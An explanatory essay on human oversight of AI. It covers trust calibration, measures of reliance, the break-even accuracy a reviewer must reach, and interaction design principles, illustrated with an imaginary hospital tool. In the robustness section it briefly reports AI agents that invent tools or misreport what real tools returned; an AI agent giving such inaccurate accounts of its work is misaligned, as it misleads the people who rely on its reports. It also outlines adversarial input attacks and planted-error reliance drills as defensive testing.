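# Human-in-the-Loop Design and Appropriate Trust in AI Systems

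## What it means to trust an AI system appropriately

A human in the loop is a person who checks, corrects or approves what an AI system produces before it takes effect. For example, programmers review code that an AI agent has written, and bank staff review transactions that a model has flagged as fraud. The person is there because the system makes mistakes. Whether they catch them depends a good deal on how much they trust the system and whether it is reliable enough to justify that trust.

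*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, gives an imaginary example that helps define the terms. Two hospitals use the same AI tool, DocBot, to draw up treatment plans. AutoMedica automates treatment planning entirely, while at BetterTogether, doctors review DocBot's plans and may change them.

At BetterTogether, the reviewer is the doctor. In other settings, the reviewer is an ordinary user, such as someone reading over a chatbot's draft before sending it. The doctor overrides DocBot by blocking its plan or replacing it with another. Reliance is the doctor's act of accepting or rejecting a plan. Trust is the doctor's willingness to depend on DocBot without being able to check its output fully, and trustworthiness is how far DocBot deserves that dependence for a given task. The doctor's trust may not rise or fall with DocBot's trustworthiness. Patients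 also have trust in the hospital's use of DocBot, and most of them will never see a review.

### When trust is appropriate

Most research on trust in automation still starts from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of studies of industrial and cockpit automation. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, which may or may not lead to behaviour. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which belongs at the intention stage. A designer can usually ignore the difference between an attitude and a willingness. Confusing either with behaviour is a more serious mistake, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what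 people do. A doctor with forty plans to sign before lunch may accept DocBot's plans without trusting it at all. Another may trust it and still write plans by hand because the software is slow to open. A log of accepted plans records how much each doctor relies on DocBot, but it can't show whether either of them trusts it.

Trust in an AI system is appropriate when it matches the system's trustworthiness, which can vary from case to case and over time. Lee and See describe this match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

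Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, good calibration is the diagonal line. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose successive versions of DocBot range from 60% to 99% correct, but the doctor's trust rises only from "fairly high" to "high". The resolution is poor because a large change in capability produces a small change in trust.

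Specificity can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, the doctor judges each of DocBot's functions separately, since it may deserve trust for choosing an antibiotic but not for dosing kidney patients. With high temporal specificity, the doctor's trust changes as DocBot's capability changes, dropping on the morning the laboratory's data feed fails and recovering when the feed returns.

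Specificity probably matters most for a reviewer, though calibration gets more attention. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that DocBot is right nine times in ten, and is equally confident in every plan. The doctor's trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but it gives the doctor no reason to stop at any particular plan, so all the wrong ones go through.

Lee and See sort the information that trust should rest on into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that method suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within that intent). A doctor who knows DocBot only from its successes has information about performance alone, and trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. If the doctor also knows that the designers built DocBot for adults, she has reason to be cautious about using it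 for a child before seeing a single error.

The evidence that Lee and See collected suggests that, if anything, trusting people make better reviewers than suspicious people do. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This is one old result, and Lee and See call it unexpected. But it fits with findings that people inclined to trust others are no more gullible and are somewhat better at predicting who deserves trust. One possible explanation, which Lee and See suggest investigating, is that trusting people adjust more readily as capability changes.

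### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. This distinction comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished the misuse of automation from its disuse. They defined misuse as overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions, and disuse as neglecting automation that could have helped.

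Lee and See give an example of each. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

Disuse can look like stubbornness, but poor design often causes it. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which they attribute to designers overlooking how rare the danger is. A hypothetical alarm for a complication that affects one patient in 1,000 might catch nearly every real case and go off wrongly for only 5% of patients without it. Among 1,000 patients, it would still produce about 50 false alarms for one real one. Staff who learn to ignore the alarm are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will also ignore it when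 the complication is real. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate functions without regard to the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. It is one cause of overreliance, but overreliance can occur without it. A doctor may carefully review an AI's wrong plan, find no error and approve it. Telling the doctor to pay more attention will not prevent this. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation based on a series of experiments, found that a mistaken view of the AI's competence can also lead to overreliance, and a mistaken view of one's own competence to underreliance.

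The two errors must be weighed against each other, because even a good reviewer can make the overall result worse. In-Mind gives a hypothetical example in which DocBot diagnoses correctly in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. If DocBot's accuracy is the same for 1,000 plans, 900 will be right. Suppose the doctor repairs 60 of the 100 wrong plans and spoils 7% of the right ones, which is 63 (both rates are invented for illustration). The hospital ends up with 897 correct plans, three fewer than if it had left DocBot alone. With a system this accurate, the reviewer has far more right plans to spoil than wrong ones to repair.

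### Robustness, or whether the system stays trustworthy

A doctor's trust in DocBot may match its performance in March but not in June, even if the doctor has not changed. Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) found in *A.I. Robustness* that researchers used the word in several incompatible ways. The formal definition they report concerns a model's insensitivity to errors in its own parameters, but the two main branches of research they describe concern natural and adversarial disturbances to the input.

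Natural disturbances are ordinary flaws in input data, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. The survey's best-known example of an error without an attacker is Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. If DocBot's developers trained it on the records of adults in a large city, and the hospital then opens a children's ward, the model may fail even if every input is clean and accurate. The categories overlap, since a camera that always works at night also produces images unlike those in a daytime training set. A reviewer may not notice a shift because the plans look the same as before, even though the doctor's trust is based on a track record with a different population.

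Deliberate attack is the case with the clearest mathematics. Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x. The attacker searches for an altered input x′ that satisfies two conditions:

- d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d measures the distance between the two inputs and ε is the largest alteration allowed
- f(x′) ≠ f(x), so that the answer changes

The distance d might be the number of pixels that differ or the largest change to any single pixel. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the two images. "Certified" robustness is a guarantee that no such x′ exists within a stated range. Physical attacks can be cruder. For example, security researchers fooled Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, with stickers on the ground.

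These examples date from 2022 or before, and AI systems have since begun to fail in new ways. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents (AI systems that carry out many steps with tools) that invent tools that do not exist or misreport what a real tool returned. It cites a 2026 finding that training models to reason better made this failure more common, so a more capable system is not necessarily more robust.

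### Where the human in the loop comes from

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to at least three fields: aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Each field gives the human a rather different job.

In aviation, the person supervises the automation. Billings (1991) wrote guidelines for NASA on cockpit automation in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, and the US National Academies later took up his definition of human-centred automation as automation that works cooperatively with its operators towards stated objectives. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) applies the same idea to current AI products. The AI is the co-pilot, and the person is the pilot, who makes the critical decisions, hands out tasks and takes them back, and keeps ultimate responsibility for the flight.

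In debates over weapons, the human in the loop is the person who authorises the use of force. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) describes human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot may act by itself while an operator watches and can override it, so it proceeds if the operator does nothing. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) finds that this usage has spread to technology companies and scholars, who apply it to the governance of AI in general, and to the White House, which applies it to US nuclear policy.

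In machine learning, the human in the loop teaches the model. In active learning, for example, the model picks out the examples it is least sure of, a person labels them, and developers train the model on those labels. The person improves later versions but need not stop any particular output. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) propose keeping the term "human-in-the-loop" for systems like this, in which the AI drives the decisions and people correct it. They prefer "AI-in-the-loop" when a physician chooses and tailors a treatment plan from candidates that an AI has generated, because the physician is in charge. Common usage has not adopted this distinction, but their question about who actually decides is a good one to ask of any hospital like BetterTogether. The user of an AI agent may now do all three jobs at once: preventing harm, authorising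 actions and supplying feedback that developers use to train the next model.

The classic objection to having people supervise automation also comes from research on aviation and process control. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and an operator stands by for emergencies. Skills decay without use, so a former expert may have become a novice by the time a crisis demands more skill than usual. Attention fails too, because even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. The operator must also judge whether the computer is doing its job well, although the company installed it because it does that job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can at most decide whether the computer's decisions look acceptable in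 general, and the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training because they seldom need a person. Bainbridge's argument was based on plants and cockpits, and it does not apply equally to all AI systems, since some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Mitchell and colleagues think it applies especially strongly to AI agents, because using them weakens the abilities needed to oversee them.

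### Two questions

One question is how principles of interaction design can guide efforts to make AI systems robust. People know a great deal that a training set leaves out, such as where the moon is likely to be. Yet when Tocchetti and colleagues summarised 380 papers in the field, they identified the absence of human-centred work as a major gap. Choosing whose knowledge to ask for, in what form, and at what point in building or running the system is as much a design decision as a technical one.

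The other question is whether human review makes trust more appropriate or merely greater. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems in the hope of reducing risk and encouraging adoption. In-Mind finds strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to adopt AI, but much weaker evidence that it reduces risk. Patients at BetterTogether may assume that the doctor can explain DocBot's plan or change it. If the doctor can do neither, the patients' trust has increased, but they receive the same treatment AutoMedica would have given them.

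## Measuring whether reliance matches reliability

Suppose BetterTogether, the imaginary hospital where doctors review DocBot's plans, wants to know whether its doctors improve the plans or merely reassure the patients. The figures that are easiest to collect once the review is running, such as how many plans the doctors accepted and how much they say they trust the tool, look much the same whether the review is good or useless. So before it builds anything, the hospital should write down what a correct plan is, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and whether it would otherwise let DocBot or the doctors work alone.

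Compliance checks tend to require less. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists ways to verify the Act's requirement for human oversight, including confirming that an operator can take control at any time and assessing whether supervisors can intervene when necessary. A hospital could pass both checks with a doctor who always intervenes in the wrong cases. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), future tests will likely range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a given setting. The experiments cost more, but a checklist can't show whether supervisors catch errors.

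### Trust scores and behaviour

The usual way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI model. Half of them also saw which words influenced the model. Participants then rated statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Average trust was 4.45 without these explanations and 4.40 with them. Yet people who had first answered wrongly switched to the AI's correct answer 38.9% of the time with explanations and 29.6% without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The trust ratings alone would not have revealed this possible change in reliance.

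The two measures can also diverge over time. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave 131 people advice on classifying images, presented as coming from an AI but prepared by the researchers. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, then 90% again. People's performance fell and recovered with the quality of the advice. Their reported trust showed no clear change after the first drop to 75%, but later fell and stayed down. People who reported more trust accepted more advice, but the correlation was only 0.37.

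The mismatch arises partly because a questionnaire asks about the system as a whole, while people accept or reject one answer at a time. Memory probably matters too, since people tend to lose trust faster than they regain it. Questionnaires may still give early warning that staff are about to abandon a tool, but they can't show that staff use it well.

Crude measures of behaviour can also mislead. Many studies count how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues point out in *Under what influence* (2026) that this measures agreement and ignores what the person would have decided anyway. A doctor who was already going to prescribe the drug that DocBot suggests has not relied on DocBot. In four medical studies with 330 clinicians, they found agreement as high as 81%, while the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied a good deal.

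### Two ratios for reliance

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by recording the person's own answer first. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The researchers set aside every case in which the first answer matched the advice, because nobody can tell from such a case who relied on whom. They then calculate two ratios from the disagreements:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
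- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. A low first ratio means underreliance, and a low second ratio means overreliance. The table below uses invented data for 100 patients. For each patient, a doctor and DocBot both answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient needs a scan.

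| Doctor's first answer | DocBot's answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Relative AI reliance is 11/22, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 75%. The doctor was right 70 times alone and 78 times with DocBot, which was right 80 times on its own.

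The doctor's final answer also matched DocBot's in exactly 80 cases, so the doctor accepted 80% of the output of a system that is 80% accurate. Reliance matched reliability overall, but some of the 80 accepted answers were wrong, and 11 of the 20 rejected ones were right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that an overall match guarantees little. If an AI gets seven answers out of ten right and the reviewer accepts seven, the final score can be anything from four to ten, depending on which seven the reviewer accepts.

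Campagner and colleagues object that each ratio uses only a fraction of the cases, which makes the estimates less certain. In the table, the second ratio is based on 12 patients, so one more mistake would lower it by eight percentage points. The ratios also leave out how often each kind of disagreement arises, so they aren't enough to calculate overall accuracy. Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour under study, because people can become attached to an answer they have just given. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the case and the advice together, as many do at work.

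### Ability to discriminate and readiness to accept

A high score on one ratio can come from good judgement or from habit. A doctor who never changes an answer has perfect relative self-reliance but shows no ability to tell when DocBot is right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, separates a person's general tendency to accept or reject advice from their ability to tell whether it is right. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

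Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases where a person and an AI disagree. Let H be the share of correct advice that the person accepts in those cases, and F the share of wrong advice. H is the first of Schemmer's ratios, and F is one minus the second. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The two quantities are then:

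- discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- leaning, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, however cautious they are. A positive c means the person leans towards rejecting advice, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting it. The doctor in the table has an H of 50% and an F of 25%, which gives a d′ of 0.67 and a c of 0.34, so the doctor has some ability to spot wrong advice and leans towards rejecting advice in general.

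The calculation puts the hotel-review experiment in a different light. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But this means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and they switched to right advice 29.6% of the time. Their d′ works out at about 0.04. They were stubborn, and they were about equally stubborn whether the AI was right or wrong. With explanations, d′ was about 0.23, which is better but still low. (Both figures come from group averages, so they are approximate.)

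Berger and colleagues found more discrimination between correct and incorrect AI advice across ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgements on subjects from skin cancer to fake news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly 0.63. Since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, people's reluctance to change their minds caused more errors than it prevented.

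Poor discrimination and a poor leaning need different remedies. In one of the ten datasets, the AI detected deceptive hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, while people managed 51%, barely better than chance. They would have done better by accepting more advice, even with no improvement in judgement. Where the leaning is already about right, a reviewer needs better evidence about individual cases, which general encouragement or warnings will not supply. Peters and Scharlau told some of their participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to use the AI's advice. These participants gained slightly less from right advice than those given a neutral instruction, and any protection from wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

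*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the same two problems without assuming bell curves. It compares the real reviewer with an ideal one who has the same information and must side with the AI in the same share of disagreements, but who chooses the best cases in which to do so. The gap between their scores is the loss from choosing the wrong cases. A second ideal reviewer, who is free to side with the AI as often as seems best, will score at least as high as the first, and any gap between those two is the loss from siding with the AI too often or too rarely.

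### The break-even point

How good does a reviewer have to be to improve on the AI? In a task with two possible answers, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, and the condition is easy to derive. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The reviewer overrides a share d of its wrong outputs (d is unrelated to d′) and a share f of its right ones. The final answer is right when the reviewer leaves a right output alone, which happens in a(1 − f) of cases, or overrides a wrong one, which happens in (1 − a)d. So:

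joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Subtracting a, the accuracy of the AI alone, leaves (1 − a)d − af. This is the share of outputs that the reviewer repairs minus the share that the reviewer spoils. It is positive only when:

d/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. If the AI is 90% accurate, the odds are nine to one, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

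A hypothetical reviewer catches 60% of the errors of an AI that is 90% accurate. If the reviewer also overrides 5% of the AI's correct outputs, d/f is 12 and joint accuracy is 0.855 + 0.060, or 91.5%. If the reviewer overrides 8% of them, d/f is 7.5 and joint accuracy falls to 88.8%, which is worse than no review. The break-even override rate is about 6.7%. This is why the hospital ended up slightly worse off when the doctor repaired 60% of DocBot's wrong plans but spoiled 7% of its right ones.

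The requirement becomes much stricter as the AI improves:

| AI accuracy | d/f must exceed | Right outputs the reviewer can override before doing net harm, if they catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 15% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |

If a system is 99% accurate, 1,000 outputs contain ten errors. A reviewer who corrects six of them improves overall accuracy only if they spoil five or fewer of the 990 correct outputs. Even a reviewer who corrects all ten lowers accuracy if they spoil eleven.

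Schoeffer and colleagues reach the same condition by counting overrides. The correct overrides must outnumber the wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts less than 80% of a 90% accurate AI's outputs therefore can't improve on the AI's accuracy. Out of 100 outputs, this reviewer overrides more than 20, but at most ten of those overrides can be correct, so the wrong ones outnumber them.

A reviewer's limited ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones also caps the possible gain. A reviewer who accepts 95% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.4, if calculated over all outputs. With a 90% accurate AI, this reviewer's joint accuracy is 89.5%. The same reviewer could do better by overriding only the most suspicious outputs, about three in every 100, but under the bell-curve model even this best threshold raises joint accuracy to only about 90.9%.

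In experiments, people's overrides of AI advice have both lowered and raised accuracy. Peters and Scharlau's participants rejected 54.8% of wrong advice and 14.5% of right advice, a ratio of 3.8. The advice was 79.7% accurate, so they needed a ratio of 3.9 to match it, and their final answers were slightly less accurate, at 79.3%. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, which Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was about 67% accurate. People in one group made about four correct overrides and ten wrong ones per 100 decisions. In another experiment the AI was only 57% accurate, and people made 21.4 correct overrides and 19.0 wrong ones per 100 decisions. This fits the formula, which requires a lower ratio when the AI is less accurate, although the tasks and participants also differed.

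One of the formula's simplifications is that it assumes only two possible answers. A doctor who rejects a wrong treatment plan may write another wrong plan. If only a share r of these replacements are right, the condition becomes dr/f > a/(1 − a), which is harder to meet.

The second simplification is to treat all mistakes as equally bad, and correcting it often strengthens the case for having a reviewer. If letting an error through does k times as much harm as spoiling a right output, the ratio has to exceed only a/[(1 − a)k]. With a 99% accurate AI and a k of 20, the threshold drops from 99 to about 5. For example, stopping an AI agent's safe action may waste a few minutes, but if the agent deletes the wrong database, a company may lose its records. This is a good argument for reviewing very accurate systems, provided that somebody estimates k before seeing the results, since a large enough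 k can justify almost any reviewer.

### What the review has to beat

The break-even condition compares human review with the AI working alone. Schoeffer and colleagues use this standard, which is the natural one if the organisation would otherwise automate the task. It also suits oversight meant to reduce the risks of an AI system, since the relevant risk is what the AI would do without a reviewer.

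Another standard is that people should do no worse with AI than they did without it. This matters most when AI is being introduced into work that a profession already does. Campagner and colleagues offer several measures for this. One divides the odds of a correct decision with AI by the odds without it, so a value above 1 means the AI helped. For the doctor in the table, who went from 70 right answers to 78, this is (78/22)/(70/30), or about 1.5. Another is the number of AI-supported decisions needed to avoid one mistake, which here is between 12 and 13.

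Schemmer and colleagues set the strictest standard, requiring the person and the AI together to outperform either one alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations fell short of this standard on average.

The same results can meet the standard of beating the unaided person but fail the standard of beating the AI alone. In the table, the doctor using DocBot gets eight more cases right than the unaided doctor but two fewer than DocBot. Peters and Scharlau's participants classified images much better with advice than without it, but were slightly less accurate than the advice itself. A vendor could truthfully report that the tool improved these people's performance, even though the tool alone did better.

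Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as "appropriate" only when the person and the AI together outperform either alone. This seems too strict. A reviewer of a 99% accurate system may have excellent judgement and still fail this test, because there is so little left to improve. It is clearer to report the quality of the person's judgement separately from the combined result. An organisation might keep a reviewer who adds no accuracy, for example because it wants someone who can answer for the decision, but it should then say so and not claim a gain in safety.

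### Designing a fair test

Choosing among these standards requires results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on comparable cases, but many evaluations omit one of the three. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) proposes randomising, for each case, whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation, so that the hard cases do not all end up in one group. The design also allows comparison with the decisions of an AI that nobody used in the experiment. When Ben-Michael applied the method to a human judge's decisions, replacing the judge with a risk score or a large language model made the classifications worse. Language models have improved so much since 2024 that this result is weak evidence about current ones, but an assessor could test a newer model in the same way.

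To calculate the two ratios, the assessor also needs to know what people would have answered unaided. Peters and Scharlau had participants classify the images without advice in one session and with advice in another, at least a day later. This avoids asking for a first answer moments before showing the AI's. Using two sessions takes twice as long, and people may improve with practice, so a careful test would include a group that gets no advice in either session.

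An accurate system may also make too few errors in an ordinary test to show precisely how often reviewers catch them. If a system is 99% accurate, a test with 1,000 ordinary outputs will contain about ten mistakes. A reviewer who catches six of them might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%. The practical solution is to plant known errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes exercises in which an organisation deliberately worsens an AI system's output, by editing its answers or giving it hostile instructions, to see whether users follow advice worse than what they would have produced themselves. In a hospital, somebody would have to stop any planted error that the doctor missed from reaching a patient.

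The planted errors should resemble the system's real errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which do not. Reviewers will score too well if the planted errors are absurd, and they will all fail if the errors are undetectable. A sensible set would include past failures, inputs unlike the training data and, where attackers are a concern, manipulated inputs.

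Planting errors also distorts the overall score. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they chose test cases so that half of its advice was wrong. In the group without explanations, people scored 55.5% alone and 53.9% with advice, so the AI seemed not to help. Berger and colleagues give a formula that combines the person's accuracy and the AI's accuracy with the two ratios, assuming that the person's errors and the AI's are independent. With the AI's accuracy set to 86% and people's behaviour unchanged, the formula predicts a score of about 65%, which is clearly better than people scored alone but about 21 points below the AI alone. A test with planted errors should therefore report the catch rate and the rate of wrong overrides, and calculate joint accuracy from the error rate expected in real use.

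This calculation assumes that people behave the same way whether errors are common or rare, which is doubtful. Reviewers who see a mistake in every second case will probably look harder than those who see one a week. Planting occasional errors in ordinary work over several months gives a better estimate than an afternoon of concentrated testing, though it takes longer to collect enough data.

Finally, a reviewer can succeed on a small test by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones and accepts seven out of ten at random from an AI that is 70% accurate. This reviewer will beat the AI 18% of the time. A larger test does not always solve the problem. With 100 outputs from a 60% accurate AI, a reviewer who accepts 95 at random beats it about 31% of the time, because a few lucky overrides are enough. A hospital is much less likely to mistake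 a reviewer who accepts nearly everything for one who catches errors if it sets the required margin over DocBot in advance and makes it large enough to rule out such luck.

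## Interaction design principles and the failures they address

Once BetterTogether has decided how to judge its doctors' reviews, it needs a screen where the doctors can do them. Interaction designers have long used short lists of principles, such as "prevent errors" and "be consistent", both to design products and to check finished ones for faults. AI systems tend to break both rules, because they make mistakes that no designer can fully prevent and may respond differently to the same input after an update. Researchers and companies have therefore written principles specifically for AI.

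### The main sets of principles

Later researchers usually start from Microsoft's 18 guidelines. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) collected 168 recommendations from industry, the press and academic papers. They grouped these into 35 concepts and dropped any that were too vague, too specific to one kind of AI or not really about AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then looked for examples of these guidelines in 13 products, and merged, split or discarded guidelines based on what they found. The final 18 are grouped by when they apply: at the start, during use, when the system is wrong, and over time.

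49 designers and researchers tested the guidelines on 20 popular products, from web search to activity trackers. They found 313 places where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it violated one. Products often didn't show why they had done something or how often they made mistakes.

The team left out some advice that matters for human review. Early drafts told designers to fall back on a person where appropriate and to tell the user when to take control. The team found few examples of either and folded both into a guideline on narrowing the service when in doubt. They also removed advice to be especially cautious with a new system, because it concerns the model and is hard to observe in an interface. These choices were reasonable for a checklist that covers email and music apps, but a hospital that used only this checklist could easily forget to decide when the doctor should take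 over. Amershi and colleagues accept that high-risk fields such as robot-assisted surgery may need their own guidelines.

Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR) publishes the People + AI Guidebook, a handbook of advice and worksheets for product teams. Its chapter *Errors + Graceful Failure* sorts errors partly by who notices them. In a "context error", the system works as designed but the user sees a mistake, as when a friend's flight confirmation creates an unwanted event in the user's calendar. In a "background error", the system is wrong and neither the user nor the system detects it. User feedback will seldom reveal these errors, so the chapter recommends a separate quality-assurance process to find them. PAIR's design principles, listed in Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), start with matching the user's autonomy to the task, the user's expertise and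 the effort of steering the system.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued more generally in 2020 that designers should aim for high levels of both automation and human control. He placed the two on separate scales, whereas engineers had often used a single scale on which more automation meant less human control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer frames the picture, chooses the moment and can change the settings. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, describes the aim as enhancing what people can do instead of replacing them. Xu also reports Shneiderman's concern that thinking of AI as a teammate may lead to systems that people can't control.

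The camera is an easy case because the photographer sees the result at once and can take another picture. A doctor with full authority over forty of DocBot's plans also formally has a high level of control, but may not have the time to use it. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that designers should make occasional intervention easy, because people will increasingly have several automated processes running around them and can't watch them all in detail.

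An intervention, in this sense, changes an automated process for a limited time, after which the automation resumes. Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. The driver might pause it while children walk past, take the wheel to avoid tree roots, or tell it to change direction further from obstacles this time. An emergency stop, by contrast, ends the process, and reconfiguration changes the system permanently. Herrmann thinks that if people constantly have to intervene, the system should be reconfigured or replaced.

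AI agents raise further problems because they work through long tasks and may remember earlier sessions. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives 14 principles from 106 papers published since 2019. Several resemble Microsoft's. Others address issues that rarely arise with a music recommender, such as shifting control between person and agent during a task and preventing unhealthy dependency.

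Three evaluators then scored nine agent products from −2 (violates the principle) to +2 (follows it). ChatGPT had the highest average, at +1.14, followed by Claude's chat product at +0.64 and Claude Code at +0.43. Character.ai, a companionship product, had the lowest, at −0.36. The products did worst on preventing dependency, averaging −1.22. Only one evaluator rated each product on each principle, so small gaps between products mean little. A high score also doesn't show that a product's users catch more errors.

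### From failure to feature

The table below covers eight principles. Consistent behaviour comes from Zhu and colleagues, and temporary takeover from Herrmann. The other six are among Microsoft's guidelines, and Google's Guidebook contains similar advice on most of them.

| Principle | Failure it addresses | Interface feature | What it assumes about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how well the system performs | People expect every answer to be right | An accuracy figure for this kind of task, next to the answer | Can apply a general rate to the case at hand |
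| Narrow the service when in doubt | The system guesses and acts on the guess | Several options, a partial answer or no answer | Knows enough to choose or to finish the job |
| Make dismissal easy | Unwanted suggestions get in the way of work | A button that removes the suggestion | Can tell that the suggestion is no use |
| Make correction easy | A wrong output stands because fixing it takes too long | Editable output and an undo button | Notices the error while it is still reversible |
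| Learn from corrections | The same mistake keeps coming back | A way to correct an output and say why | Corrects accurately, and for reasons developers can interpret |
| Announce changes | People rely on an outdated idea of what the system does well | A notice after each update that says what changed | Reads the notice and adjusts |
| Behave consistently | Errors look random, so nobody learns where to expect them | Similar cases get similar treatment | Uses the system often enough to learn its habits |
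| Allow temporary takeover | The only choices are to let the process run or shut it down | Controls to pause it, take over or change a limit for one case | Is watching at the right moment and has the skill |

Many of these features are useless if nobody notices the error. An undo button also works only when the effects are reversible, so an agent can restore a deleted draft but can't take back an email that someone has read.

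To learn from corrections, developers need to know why users made them. *Errors + Graceful Failure* describes a person who rejects a recipe app's suggestions every evening. The recipes may be fine, but the person works nights and wants breakfast. In a hospital, a doctor might reject DocBot's antibiotic because the pharmacy has run out of it. If the developers treat this as a medical correction, they will teach the model something false. *Feedback + Control*, another chapter of Google PAIR's Guidebook, advises giving ambiguous feedback less weight when tuning the model. DocBot could also ask the doctor for a reason.

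The principle of consistency is controversial because Zhu and colleagues tell designers to put it ahead of accuracy. They cite experiments by Daronnat and colleagues in which people could compensate for predictable errors but not for random ones. Suppose one version of DocBot is right 90% of the time and makes nearly all its mistakes on kidney patients, while another is right 92% of the time and makes mistakes anywhere. An experienced doctor may get better results with the first. A new doctor who hasn't learned the pattern would probably do better with the second. An update could also make the experienced doctor's knowledge obsolete, so designers have good reason to announce changes and say which kinds of cases they affect.

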